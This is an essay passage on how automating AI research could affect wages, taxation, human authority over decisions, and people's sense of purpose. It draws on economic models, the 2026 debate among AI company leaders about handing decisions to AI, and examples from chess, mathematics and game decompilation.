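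1. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, their limited number would hold back everything else. That work would become more and more valuable until it was worth using AI for it too. AI therefore doesn't leave people a bottleneck to specialise in.
2. Once AI does all kinds of bottleneck work, a person who does some of it adds only as much as the compute they save, and earns what that compute is worth.
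3. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but it pays less than the compute that could replace them. If it paid more, companies would automate it.
4. Compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't, so wages stop rising with output and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of output shrinks. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 and workers' pay grows from 60 to 70, they are better off by a sixth, though their share has fallen from 60% to 7%.

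Better software doesn't necessarily cut wages in this model either. If every job needs half as much compute, each chip-hour produces twice as much and is worth twice as much, so the cost of using AI for a given job stays the same. Wages fall in jobs where AI's efficiency improves faster than it does in other jobs.

Restrepo's figures also suggest that labour could keep a large share for some time. He estimates that the human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then do 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing as the computers. If computing capacity doubled every seven months, as it has recently, computers would catch up in roughly 9 to 13 years. But this assumes that AI needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, and a fast takeoff in software could make that assumption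 badly wrong.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI, because otherwise they could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This argument holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Workers in such a zone would also need land, energy and machines, and AI companies might outbid them for all three. Restrepo accepts this limit but thinks it is modest, since AI would help expand the supply of such resources. Even if he is right, workers' total earnings could rise while people whose skills had become cheap to replace suffered severe losses.

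### Korinek's race between automation and investment

Restrepo mostly describes where the economy ends up, while Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look more closely at how it gets there. In their model, AI takes over tasks in order of complexity, which pushes people into the remaining tasks and lowers their pay. Automation also makes it worthwhile to build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and raises pay. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which effect is faster.

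| Scenario | What happens to output | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise nearly as fast as output |
| AI takes over all tasks within 20 years | Eventually grows 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AI takes over all tasks within 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
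| AI takes over many tasks at once, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Grows as machines accumulate | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The starting values in Korinek and Suh's paper imply an initial wage of about 1.40 in the model's units. The wage then falls to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. In the model, 0.5 is also what a worker could produce with no machines at all. This result can fit with Restrepo's more optimistic one because the two use different starting points. Restrepo's guarantee is relative to an earlier economy that had no compute. Korinek and Suh's workers, whose situation is much closer to that of real workers, start out with plenty of machines that need people to run them, and they lose that advantage when machines can run without people.

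If the model is changed so that production also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even in the slowest scenario. In one simulation they peak after about 10 years. But if AI also automates research, wages can rise again after the collapse, because new technology makes each hour of work more productive. That recovery requires progress across the economy, so if a takeoff mainly improved AI's ability to improve AI, wages might fall well before they recovered.

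Korinek and Suh also find that a government could keep wages growing by holding automation back. At first this lowers output only slightly, but eventually the economy produces a tiny fraction of what it could have.

### Work that might last

Physical work looks safest at first, because AI can spread through existing computers while robots have to be built. Korinek and Suh point out that walking over uneven ground, which people find easy, takes a machine a great deal of computation. The protection lasts only until robots are both capable and cheap. A robot that cost $100,000 and worked 6,000 hours a year for five years would cost about $3.30 an hour, excluding power and repairs. Pay for physical work could fall before robots reach that point if millions of displaced office workers started looking for physical jobs.

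The law could reserve some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention judges, lawmakers and priests, although custom protects priests more than law does. With enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after AI could do everything. But there are few judges, so a society would have to reserve far more kinds of work, which would reduce output. The rules would also be hard to defend if AI judges proved clearly fairer than human ones. And requiring a human signature by law wouldn't necessarily create much work for the person who signs.

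In other services, buyers may prefer a person. Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as people think. He imagines an AI therapist that is available at any hour, never tires and knows its patient perfectly, and asks who would still insist on a human. He also asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from better treatment because it lacked a human touch. His doubts are reasonable for services that people buy for the result, but much weaker for a live concert or a football match, where people pay to see humans perform. Compute can't replace that, so its cost doesn't limit the performers' wages. Their wages still depend on customers' incomes, so a musician whose audience has lost its wages will struggle too.

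Of the three, I expect a real preference for human workers to last longest, but nobody knows how many jobs it could support. A few people would also keep roles in laboratories, setting aims and validating results.

### How much time people would have

Workers can adjust to new technology if it moves slowly enough. Suppose someone spends two years training for a job that AI will take over in ten years. They get eight years of pay. If AI progressed ten times as fast, it would take over the job after one year, halfway through their training. In Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, wages collapse in less time than it takes to complete a four-year degree.

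Governments would also struggle to respond in time. A new tax or benefit needs legislation, staff and payment systems, and officials may spend a year establishing that a rise in unemployment isn't due to an ordinary recession. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare emergency plans before a labour-market shock happens.

The main reply is that drug trials, construction and elections take time, however fast AI research moves. Anthropic expects such delays to determine how quickly most people's lives change, even if compute determines the speed of AI research itself.

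This argument is strong for new medicines and machines but weaker for jobs. A company doesn't have to build a factory to replace its translators. A drug trial may still take six years even if AI takes over analysing its data in the first. The slow pace of elections also delays help for people who have lost their wages. The argument makes something like Korinek and Suh's last scenario more likely. In that scenario, AI takes over much of office work quickly and the rest slowly, and wages recover only after years in which many people would need another income.

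### Income without wages

Governments already support people who can't work, but they pay for it largely by taxing people who do. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, report that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour. Suppose an economy produces 100, pays 60 of it in wages and taxes wages at 25%, which raises 15. If wages fell to 10, more people would need support, but the same tax would raise only 2.5, and even a 100% tax on wages would raise only 10.

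Korinek and Lockwood would tax spending instead. If people in the same economy spent 75, a 20% tax on their purchases would still raise 15, wherever their money came from. A tax on AI services works the same way if only the final customer pays it. They advise against taxing robots or compute at this stage, because that would discourage the investment that makes the economy richer. They would also tax unusually high profits from land, unique datasets or a monopoly, since companies would make the underlying investments anyway.

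Taxes on spending could fail too. *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) considers a later stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and put nearly all the proceeds into more chips and power plants. Output would soar, but people would buy little of it, so these taxes would raise little. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Too high a rate would slow the capital's growth, while too low a rate would leave people waiting for benefits they might never see. In a simple version of the model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%.

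People could also own shares in the AI companies or data centres that replace their labour. Shareholders would gain as income moved from labour to capital, but people who live from one wage to the next have no money to buy shares. Korinek and Lockwood suggest several ways to spread ownership. A public fund could invest in AI companies, governments could give every citizen a stake, or companies could promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Such promises are voluntary, so they depend on companies choosing to keep them. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

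Such a stake would have to be large to replace wages. If AI companies made $5 trillion a year in profit and a public fund owned a tenth of them, each of about 340 million Americans would receive roughly $1,500 a year, which is too little to live on. If profits grew tenfold, the same stake would pay each person about $15,000 a year without any new law or tax. If AI fell short of expectations, the fund would earn little, but people would still have their jobs.

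An American fund would do nothing for people in countries without large AI companies. Those countries could tax AI services sold to their own residents, or buy foreign shares while they could still afford them. In any country, a stake costs much less before investors expect AI to replace most labour. People can also demand a stake more effectively while companies and governments still need their work.

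## Which decisions would stay with people

Benefits, public funds and shares in AI companies can replace wages only as long as those in power keep honoring them. Today governments and companies have practical reasons to keep people content, because they depend on people's work, taxes and spending. If AI took over the work, people would have to rely more on votes, laws and goodwill to keep any authority.

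### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over society even if no AI system rebelled and nobody plotted to seize power. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer them partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly by being needed. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A company needs workers, and a culture needs people to create ideas and pass them on.
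3. If AI does this work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Their deliberate choices also count for less, since a customer without an income can't buy much.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI would help them do it more effectively.
5. Trouble in one part of society spreads to others. For example, a rich company can lobby for looser rules, which then make it richer.
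6. If economies, states and cultures all drift away from what people want, people may end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and unable to reverse the change.

Being needed gives people influence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever run without people. Soldiers and officials use this influence when they refuse to join a coup, and they have it even if no constitution grants it.

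The fifth step weakens the obvious remedy of using one institution to correct another. Voters can elect a government that regulates AI companies, but those companies may have paid for the campaign and supplied the AI systems that voters ask for advice. Kulveit and colleagues think democracy could survive formally while people lost real control.

Retired people are a good counterexample to the third step. Most do no paid work, yet democratic governments protect their pensions because they vote. But retired people live among workers who expect to need pensions themselves, and the officials who pay them have elderly parents. Nobody has seen how well votes protect people when the state needs no one's work.

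*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. This is a large assumption, because people who are losing out may fight back while they still have influence. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. The objection is weaker for a software-driven fast takeoff, because a company could make a lot of progress with its existing chips before any backlash slowed it down.

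In a fast takeoff, AI researchers would lose their bargaining power first, once AI research no longer required people. Governments would probably still need soldiers, nurses and electricians for years afterwards. During that limited time, people might still be able to win lasting legal protections.

### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about incentives. It draws on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that lives on oil revenue can fund itself without a healthy, educated population. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on AI revenue to lose interest in people for the same reason.

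Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education and later collects $300,000 in extra tax because the child grows up to earn more. If AI does the adult's job, the government never gets the money back, so it has to value education for some other reason.

Oil states have turned out very differently, however. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers face a serious threat of revolt, which gives them a reason to spend money on the public. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government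 with AI surveillance and armed drones.

Norway is the strongest counterexample to the curse. It had a stable democracy, working courts and little corruption before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, resembles Norway more than Equatorial Guinea in this respect, because it was a rich democracy long before it had any AI revenue.

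Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Norwegians still staff its courts, hospitals and army. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive one large source of income that needs few workers, but not that they would survive if the state hardly needed workers at all. Norway also had decades to decide what to do with the money, and knowing that the oil would run out gave it a reason to develop other industries. AI revenue might arrive much faster and never run out.

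The comparison may also be too pessimistic, because a ruler can seize an oil field more easily than a technology that anyone can download. Open-weight models could spread the gains, though people would still need chips to run them.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. A rise towards the shares that oil states get from oil would be a warning sign, but it would not prove that people had lost power, since a government could tax AI companies heavily to pay its citizens. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. That seems a fairer reading of the oil evidence than treating the curse as the expected result.

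### Signing and deciding

People could keep the legal right to make a decision after losing the ability to make it well. A person has formal authority if a decision needs their signature, and effective authority if they also understand the options and could choose differently. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) quotes James Madison, who asked in the 1780s whether "parchment barriers", or limits set down in writing, were enough to hold back the spirit of power. A legal right to approve decisions is similarly weak protection if the person who holds it can't tell when to refuse.

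Imagine a company whose AI systems do all its research. They propose a $5 billion training run to build their successor, and company rules require the board's approval before it can start. The nine directors have two hours and a ten-page summary written by another AI system. The options it lists are a large run now, a smaller run now and a large run next month. It omits the option of waiting until outsiders have checked the plan. None of the directors has ever trained a model, and the company's last human researchers left three years ago.

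The directors have full formal authority, but their effective authority depends on whether they would have voted differently if the plan had been dangerous. The table compares four boards, using invented figures. The last two have an independent team of experts that flags about 60% of dangerous plans and mistakenly flags about 10% of safe ones.

| Board | Safe plans it approves | Dangerous plans it approves | Difference |
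|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | None |
| Refuses one plan in ten at random | 90% | 90% | None |
| Refuses whenever the team raises the alarm | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Ignores half of the alarms for fear of falling behind | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

A board that sometimes says no can look independent even if its refusals have nothing to do with the danger, so the number of vetoes is poor evidence of real authority.

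Even the third board has a hard job. If one plan in 20 is dangerous, a plan that sets off the alarm has a 24% chance of being dangerous, so about three alarms in four are false. If research is moving ten times as fast as before, each false alarm that delays a run by a month holds up as much progress as ten months of research used to produce. Directors who fear losing to a rival will be tempted to behave like the fourth board, which understands the warning but doesn't feel free to act on it.

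A minister who signs a budget or a general who approves a plan could also come to rely on AI systems they can't understand. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Sam Altman described a future in which a whole society does this and drifts in a strange direction, although nobody means any harm. He listed this as one of three "scary categories", along with deliberate misuse and a rogue AI. It may be the hardest of the three to notice, because officials would still formally approve every decision.

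### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems, according to people familiar with the company's internal discussions cited by Axios (Mills, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, 25 November 2026).

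Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Mills contrasted these views with statements by two of Amodei's rivals, neither of whom named Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

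Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He accepted that some uses might need to slow or stop, and that AI might need limits on how autonomously it builds its successors. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

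The evidence about Anthropic's employees comes from unnamed people and doesn't show how many hold the view. Amodei's earlier remarks are on the record, but they fit with his denial if turning over safety-critical cases means letting AI operate a car or a machine rather than govern a country. The executives also compete for customers and political support, so they all have reasons to exaggerate their differences. Castro points out that their stated positions are similar. Altman, for example, also used the words "terrible idea" to describe a gradual handover of society's future. On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

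Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, thinks much of the industry already expects AI to take over running companies and governments, a view he calls the "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. This belief could help bring the outcome about, since people are less likely to build defences against something they think they can't prevent.

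Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is useful, but completing many tasks can amount to governing. Suppose an AI system decides a million disability benefit claims a year, and the law is unclear in 100,000 of them. Each claim is a task, but the system's interpretation of the law determines whether those 100,000 people get an income, and no legislator voted on that interpretation. Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only cases like this. It applies equally to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, since all three sell AI that does people's work.

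### Should people delegate at all?

The best argument for delegating some decisions is that people die when a worse decision-maker stays in charge. Supporters point to self-driving cars. If human drivers killed 40,000 people a year and automated cars would kill 4,000, a rule that kept people at the wheel would lead to 36,000 more deaths a year, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families. People can also keep control while delegating. Passengers already trust pilots, and legislators can still decide which cars may use the roads and withdraw permission if crashes rise.

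Human judgement also has faults that people have put up with only because there was no alternative. Officials get tired, take bribes and treat similar cases differently. If an AI system decided benefit claims more accurately and explained each decision, a claimant might have more real control over the outcome than they would with an overworked official.

The best case for never delegating certain decisions holds even if AI makes no mistakes. Pope Leo XIV presented it to a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026, in an address published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave those who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". In the translation in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding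 AI’s development*, he said decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". The board in the example above would fail that standard because its oversight is neither effective nor informed.

People don't have to share the Pope's religion to accept this argument. If a court sends an innocent person to prison, someone should have to answer for it, and an AI system can't be ashamed or lose its job. Self-government is also valuable apart from its results. A wise king might run a country better than its voters do, but few people in democracies would want one. Amodei makes a similar comparison with autocracy, writing that efficiency and security don't justify sacrificing "legitimacy or self-determination".

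There are also practical arguments for leaving these decisions to people. As in AI research, people who stop making a decision lose the skill to make it, and may then be unable to take over again. If every court used the same model, it could also repeat the same mistake in many cases, including on appeal.

Neither case covers every decision. Delegation is easiest to defend when people agree on the aim, can measure the result and can take the job back.

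| Decision | Do people agree on the aim? | Can they measure the result? | Can they take the job back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Mostly | Yes, by counting crashes | Yes, while enough people can drive |
| Designing a cancer drug | Yes | Yes, though trials are slow | Yes, while people still study the disease |
| Sentencing a criminal | No | Only partly | Yes, if people still train as judges |
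| Using lethal force | Often not | Often only after people have died | Perhaps not, if the enemy has automated too |
| Building the next AI system | No | Not reliably | Perhaps not, if nobody else can do the work |

Lethal force is the hardest case, because a country that refuses to delegate it to AI could lose a war. The Pope urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Mills reports that Amodei has said such weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first. Both positions are reasonable responses to the same danger. A ban would remove the pressure to delegate, but only if governments could check that their rivals were complying.

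The case for full delegation is weakest for building the next AI system, even though AI may become much better at the technical work than any person. A mistake in building it could affect every other decision in the table, because the new system might later drive the cars, advise the judges and control the weapons.

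## What people would do when AI does it better

Even if people stayed safe, kept their authority over the most important decisions and had enough income without wages, they would still want something to do. An AI system could do almost anything they chose faster and better. Philosophers discussed this problem long before it seemed a practical concern. Chess and Go players have faced a small version of it for years, and mathematicians began to face a larger one in the autumn of 2026.

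### Life after necessity

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagines a utopia where machines supply everything people need. He concludes that the only thing left to do would be to play games, and defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but accepts rules that forbid this because without them there would be no game.

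By this definition, almost any kind of work could become a game. Someone in Suits's utopia who loves carpentry could build a house by hand, and someone who loves science could work on a problem without looking up the answer. But near the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people deciding that a life of mere games isn't worth living. They convince themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved problems need solving again, and they come to see the computers as enemies.

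In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work because he thinks such work is bad for most people. He worries more that automation will break the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If AI cures the diseases, for example, people can no longer achieve that themselves. People could respond by merging with technology to keep up, which Danaher calls the Cyborg Utopia. He prefers the Virtual Utopia, where people stop seeking achievements like these and pursue games and other projects with low stakes, including ordinary ones like chess that don't need virtual reality.

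In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, nobody has to work for a living, but people still have practical reasons to exercise, study or bring up children. In deep redundancy, technology removes those reasons too. For example, a person with no job might still run to stay fit, but if a pill gave the same fitness, they would need another reason to run.

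Bostrom thinks much would remain for people. They could still have pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake, and set themselves artificial goals. They would also have ties to particular people and traditions. For example, if a woman promised her late father that she would tend his garden, a robot gardener can't keep the promise for her. Fully automated AI research would bring shallow redundancy much sooner than deep redundancy, which also requires advances in medicine and robotics.

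### Research that nobody needs

Games may be a poor substitute for research, because much of the value of research comes from people needing the answer. A scientist who spends 20 years on a malaria drug wants children to stop dying. If AI has already made the drug, solving the same problem as a puzzle won't save anyone.

Ending malaria is plainly better for the world than letting it continue so that scientists can feel useful, but the scientists may still lose something when AI does the work.

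Another argument is that few researchers were ever indispensable. A scientist who discovers a drug six months before a rival would have contributes only those six months, and most scientists find that enough. But six months of earlier treatment can save many lives, whereas full automation could reduce a scientist's contribution to nothing. Research also needed the profession as a whole, even if any one scientist could be replaced.

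The best argument for people continuing to do research when AI does it better is that nobody can understand something on another person's behalf. An AI system can prove a theorem, but a person who wants to know why it is true still has to think it through. This argument applies well to pure mathematics and history, where understanding is much of the aim, but far less to malaria research, so people who chose their field to help others would lose the most.

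### Chess and Go

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and people kept playing chess. Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. The pandemic and a popular television series contributed a lot to that growth, and chess engines didn't prevent it. Players use engines to study and to analyse finished games, but tournaments ban them during play.

In Go, strong programs seem to have made people better players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. Players made significantly better decisions once such programs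 existed. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and those moves became more closely associated with good play.

The study can't prove that AI caused the improvement. Because an AI program judged the moves, players who memorised AI openings would have scored better even if they didn't understand them. Better play didn't console everyone. Lee retired in 2019, explaining that even the top human player could no longer be the best.

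### Mathematics after the Riemann proof

Mathematics is a better test than chess, because other people use its results. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent many years trying to prove it. Her husband, Aaronson, published some of her messages from that night in *Shtetl-Optimized*. She found the paper "horribly written" and impossible to read without AI's help. She still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural idea, so she could see mathematics left to do even though the AI had settled whether the conjecture was true.

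On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, writes that the announcement sent shivers down his spine and was like waking up to find that a mountain outside the window had vanished. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved another famous conjecture, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, asked whether anyone could blame him for drinking. A week before the Riemann proof, Avigad (2026) had written in *The Future of Mathematics* that "everyone is anxious", though he expected mathematics to thrive.

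Some mathematicians were angry about OpenAI's October release. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) notes that many people mocked this complaint. But he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, partly because people who understood the new ideas could find uses for them.

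The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check but no person has read in full. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs used to give people insight as well as certainty, and that this one gives them no insight. That was a fair description of the original code, but it became less fair over the next ten days, which McBurnett (2026) records in *After the heroes*. A team at Anthropic cut the proof to about 300,000 lines, one mathematician published a 265-page explanation, and another produced a readable 73-page account. About ninety people and their coding agents also checked a rival 940-page proof written without AI, and found that it depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

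People directed this work, but AI did much of it. For example, Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote the 265 pages. Mathematicians therefore can't count on AI leaving explanation to them, though they will still have mathematics to understand.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains why this feels like such a loss. Solving a hard problem used to produce new techniques, attract students and give others something to build on, so mathematicians could reward the proof and get these other benefits too. AI can produce proofs without those benefits, and proofs may now pile up faster than anyone can check, explain or absorb them. Tao would give more credit for the later stages, above all for working a result into the standard theory of its field, which he considers the most valuable stage and the hardest for AI to speed up.

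Tao also warns that explanations can be too polished. As a young man, he came to understand Jean Bourgain's way of thinking by struggling through Bourgain's papers. An AI explanation that makes every step look equally easy could deprive students of that struggle.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect an end to the "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to be first. They would base hiring on talks, discussion and mentoring as well as papers. According to McBurnett, Etingof has been a part-time consultant for Anthropic since July, though Etingof says he held his views before then. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes, but does not predict, a worse future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics and the subject stalls anyway.

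Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, makes the boldest case for continuing to do mathematics. He says that mathematicians have always decided which theorems matter and should now do so openly, even if outsiders accuse them of moving the goalposts. In his words, people are "the ultimate reference point, not a runner being chased". His proposal differs from the self-deception in Suits's ending because he doesn't pretend that old problems need solving again. He wants mathematicians to change what they value now that proofs are easy to produce. He also thinks society will need many mathematically trained people to keep control of its machines, which would give the work a practical purpose again. Mathematicians have an obvious interest in believing this, but the difficulty of overseeing AI research gives it some support.

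### The decompilers

Decompilation means reconstructing the source code of a finished program. Volunteers do it to old video games, and in the strictest form their code must compile to exactly the same machine code as the original. A medium-sized game used to take a group several years. The website decomp.dev, founded in 2024, listed these projects and showed how much of each game was complete, which helped keep the volunteers motivated.

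On 15 October 2026 the site's founder, known as Encounter, announced that the site was winding down. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Encounter's complaint that AI had turned the progress display into "a hollow numbers game". People were copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI, giving little back to the volunteers who had started them. Others rushed out crude versions for PC. *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (VGC, 2026) adds that Encounter saw decompilation mainly as research into how the games worked, but many newcomers had no idea how their code worked.

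The hobby hasn't ended, however. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* explains that the site closed its main index and stopped accepting new projects, but still tracks existing ones. Encounter, who ran the site alone, didn't have the energy or desire to define good decompilation for hundreds of projects. Encounter doesn't blame AI itself, which can speed the work up considerably with good human guidance, and says the new attention also brought sincere contributors.

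### Why the hobby suffered and chess didn't

Machines surpassed people in chess and Go by a wider margin than in decompilation, so the size of AI's lead can't explain the difference. Suits's definition of a game offers a better explanation. Checkmate has no value outside the rules of chess, so players gain nothing by letting an engine deliver it unless they are cheating. But decompilation can lead to a PC version of an old game, which many fans want regardless of who wrote the code, so some people had a reason to use AI as soon as it offered a shortcut.

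| | Do people want the result if a machine produces it? | Can people do it again? | Can they keep machines out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Rarely, outside study | Yes, every game starts afresh | Mostly, through bans and checks for cheating |
| Mathematics | Yes | They can't be first again, but they can find a better proof | Only partly, through what journals and departments reward |
| Decompilation | Yes | They can, but few would repeat years of work | Hardly, because anyone can copy open code |

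The comparison suggests that AI research would fare worse than chess, though three fields are too few to prove a rule, and people who decompile software have had only months to adapt, while chess players had decades. Companies want better models regardless of who or what builds them, so researchers could hardly keep the work for themselves by agreeing to use slower human methods. They could still study AI to understand it, as mathematicians may study a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

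### What Anthropic's staff miss

Some employees at Anthropic already describe a loss of purpose, although they have kept their jobs and pay. One wrote that when everything works well, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". Another, who hadn't written any code for about five months, called handing work to Claude "a crazy adventure".

A third employee missed exchanging favours with colleagues. Asking a colleague to help get a script running used to create a small obligation and make the two people more aware of each other. Claude helps faster and creates no obligation, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". The decompilers lost something similar when strangers began finishing their projects. In both cases, people had cooperated because they needed one another's help, and became friends as a result. People who no longer need help would have to arrange that contact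 on purpose, as chess players do by joining clubs.

Anthropic chose these remarks from internal discussions in the spring of 2026, so they show that some people feel this way but not how many.

### What research on unemployment can show

Studies of unemployment suggest that people often do badly without work. *Marienthal* (Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, 1933), a study of an Austrian village whose factory had closed, found that people borrowed about half as many library books as before, despite having far more free time. Jahoda later argued that a job provides a timetable, company, a shared purpose, status and regular activity, as well as pay. *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser, 2009) combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of those in work.

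Most of these people had lost income and status as well as work, so the figures can't show how people would feel if everyone stopped working and had enough money. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) isolates the effect of status by following unemployed Germans into retirement. Their daily lives barely changed, since they had no job before or after, but they became markedly more satisfied with life. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from being out of work when others expect you to have a job.

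An experiment in Bangladesh suggests the opposite. For *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues gave some Rohingya refugees paid survey work and gave others a similar amount of money without requiring work. The paid work improved wellbeing far more than the money alone, and two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a time without pay. The refugees had very little else to do, so the benefit might be smaller for people with clubs, gardens and families nearby. If nobody had a job, the shame of unemployment might disappear, as it does at retirement, but people would still have to find the company and routine that jobs provide somewhere else.

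## Ways to slow the process or keep people in it

People would have more time to prepare for these changes if AI research were automated more slowly, and more influence over them if they kept a real part in the work. Neither is likely to happen by itself, because a company gains speed each time it removes a human step. Most proposals start with finding out what AI companies are doing, since the companies use their newest systems for research before outsiders see them.

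### Reporting and auditors

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report on their use of AI in research, both to officials and to outside auditors. The reports could cover three subjects:

- **Whether an intelligence explosion is possible:** how a company divides its research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. Economists need these figures to estimate r, the returns to research effort.
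- **Whether one has begun:** what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.
- **Whether people still have control:** how the company decides to use an AI system more widely, which important research decisions involve AI, who oversees it and what has gone wrong.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which Chan wrote with a different group, also suggests tracking how researchers use their time. Spending is a good place to start because companies already record it, but it is a poor measure of the human contribution. A company could spend 5% of its research budget on people and still be unable to work without them. Companies would also need common definitions, such as which code to count when they report the share written by AI.

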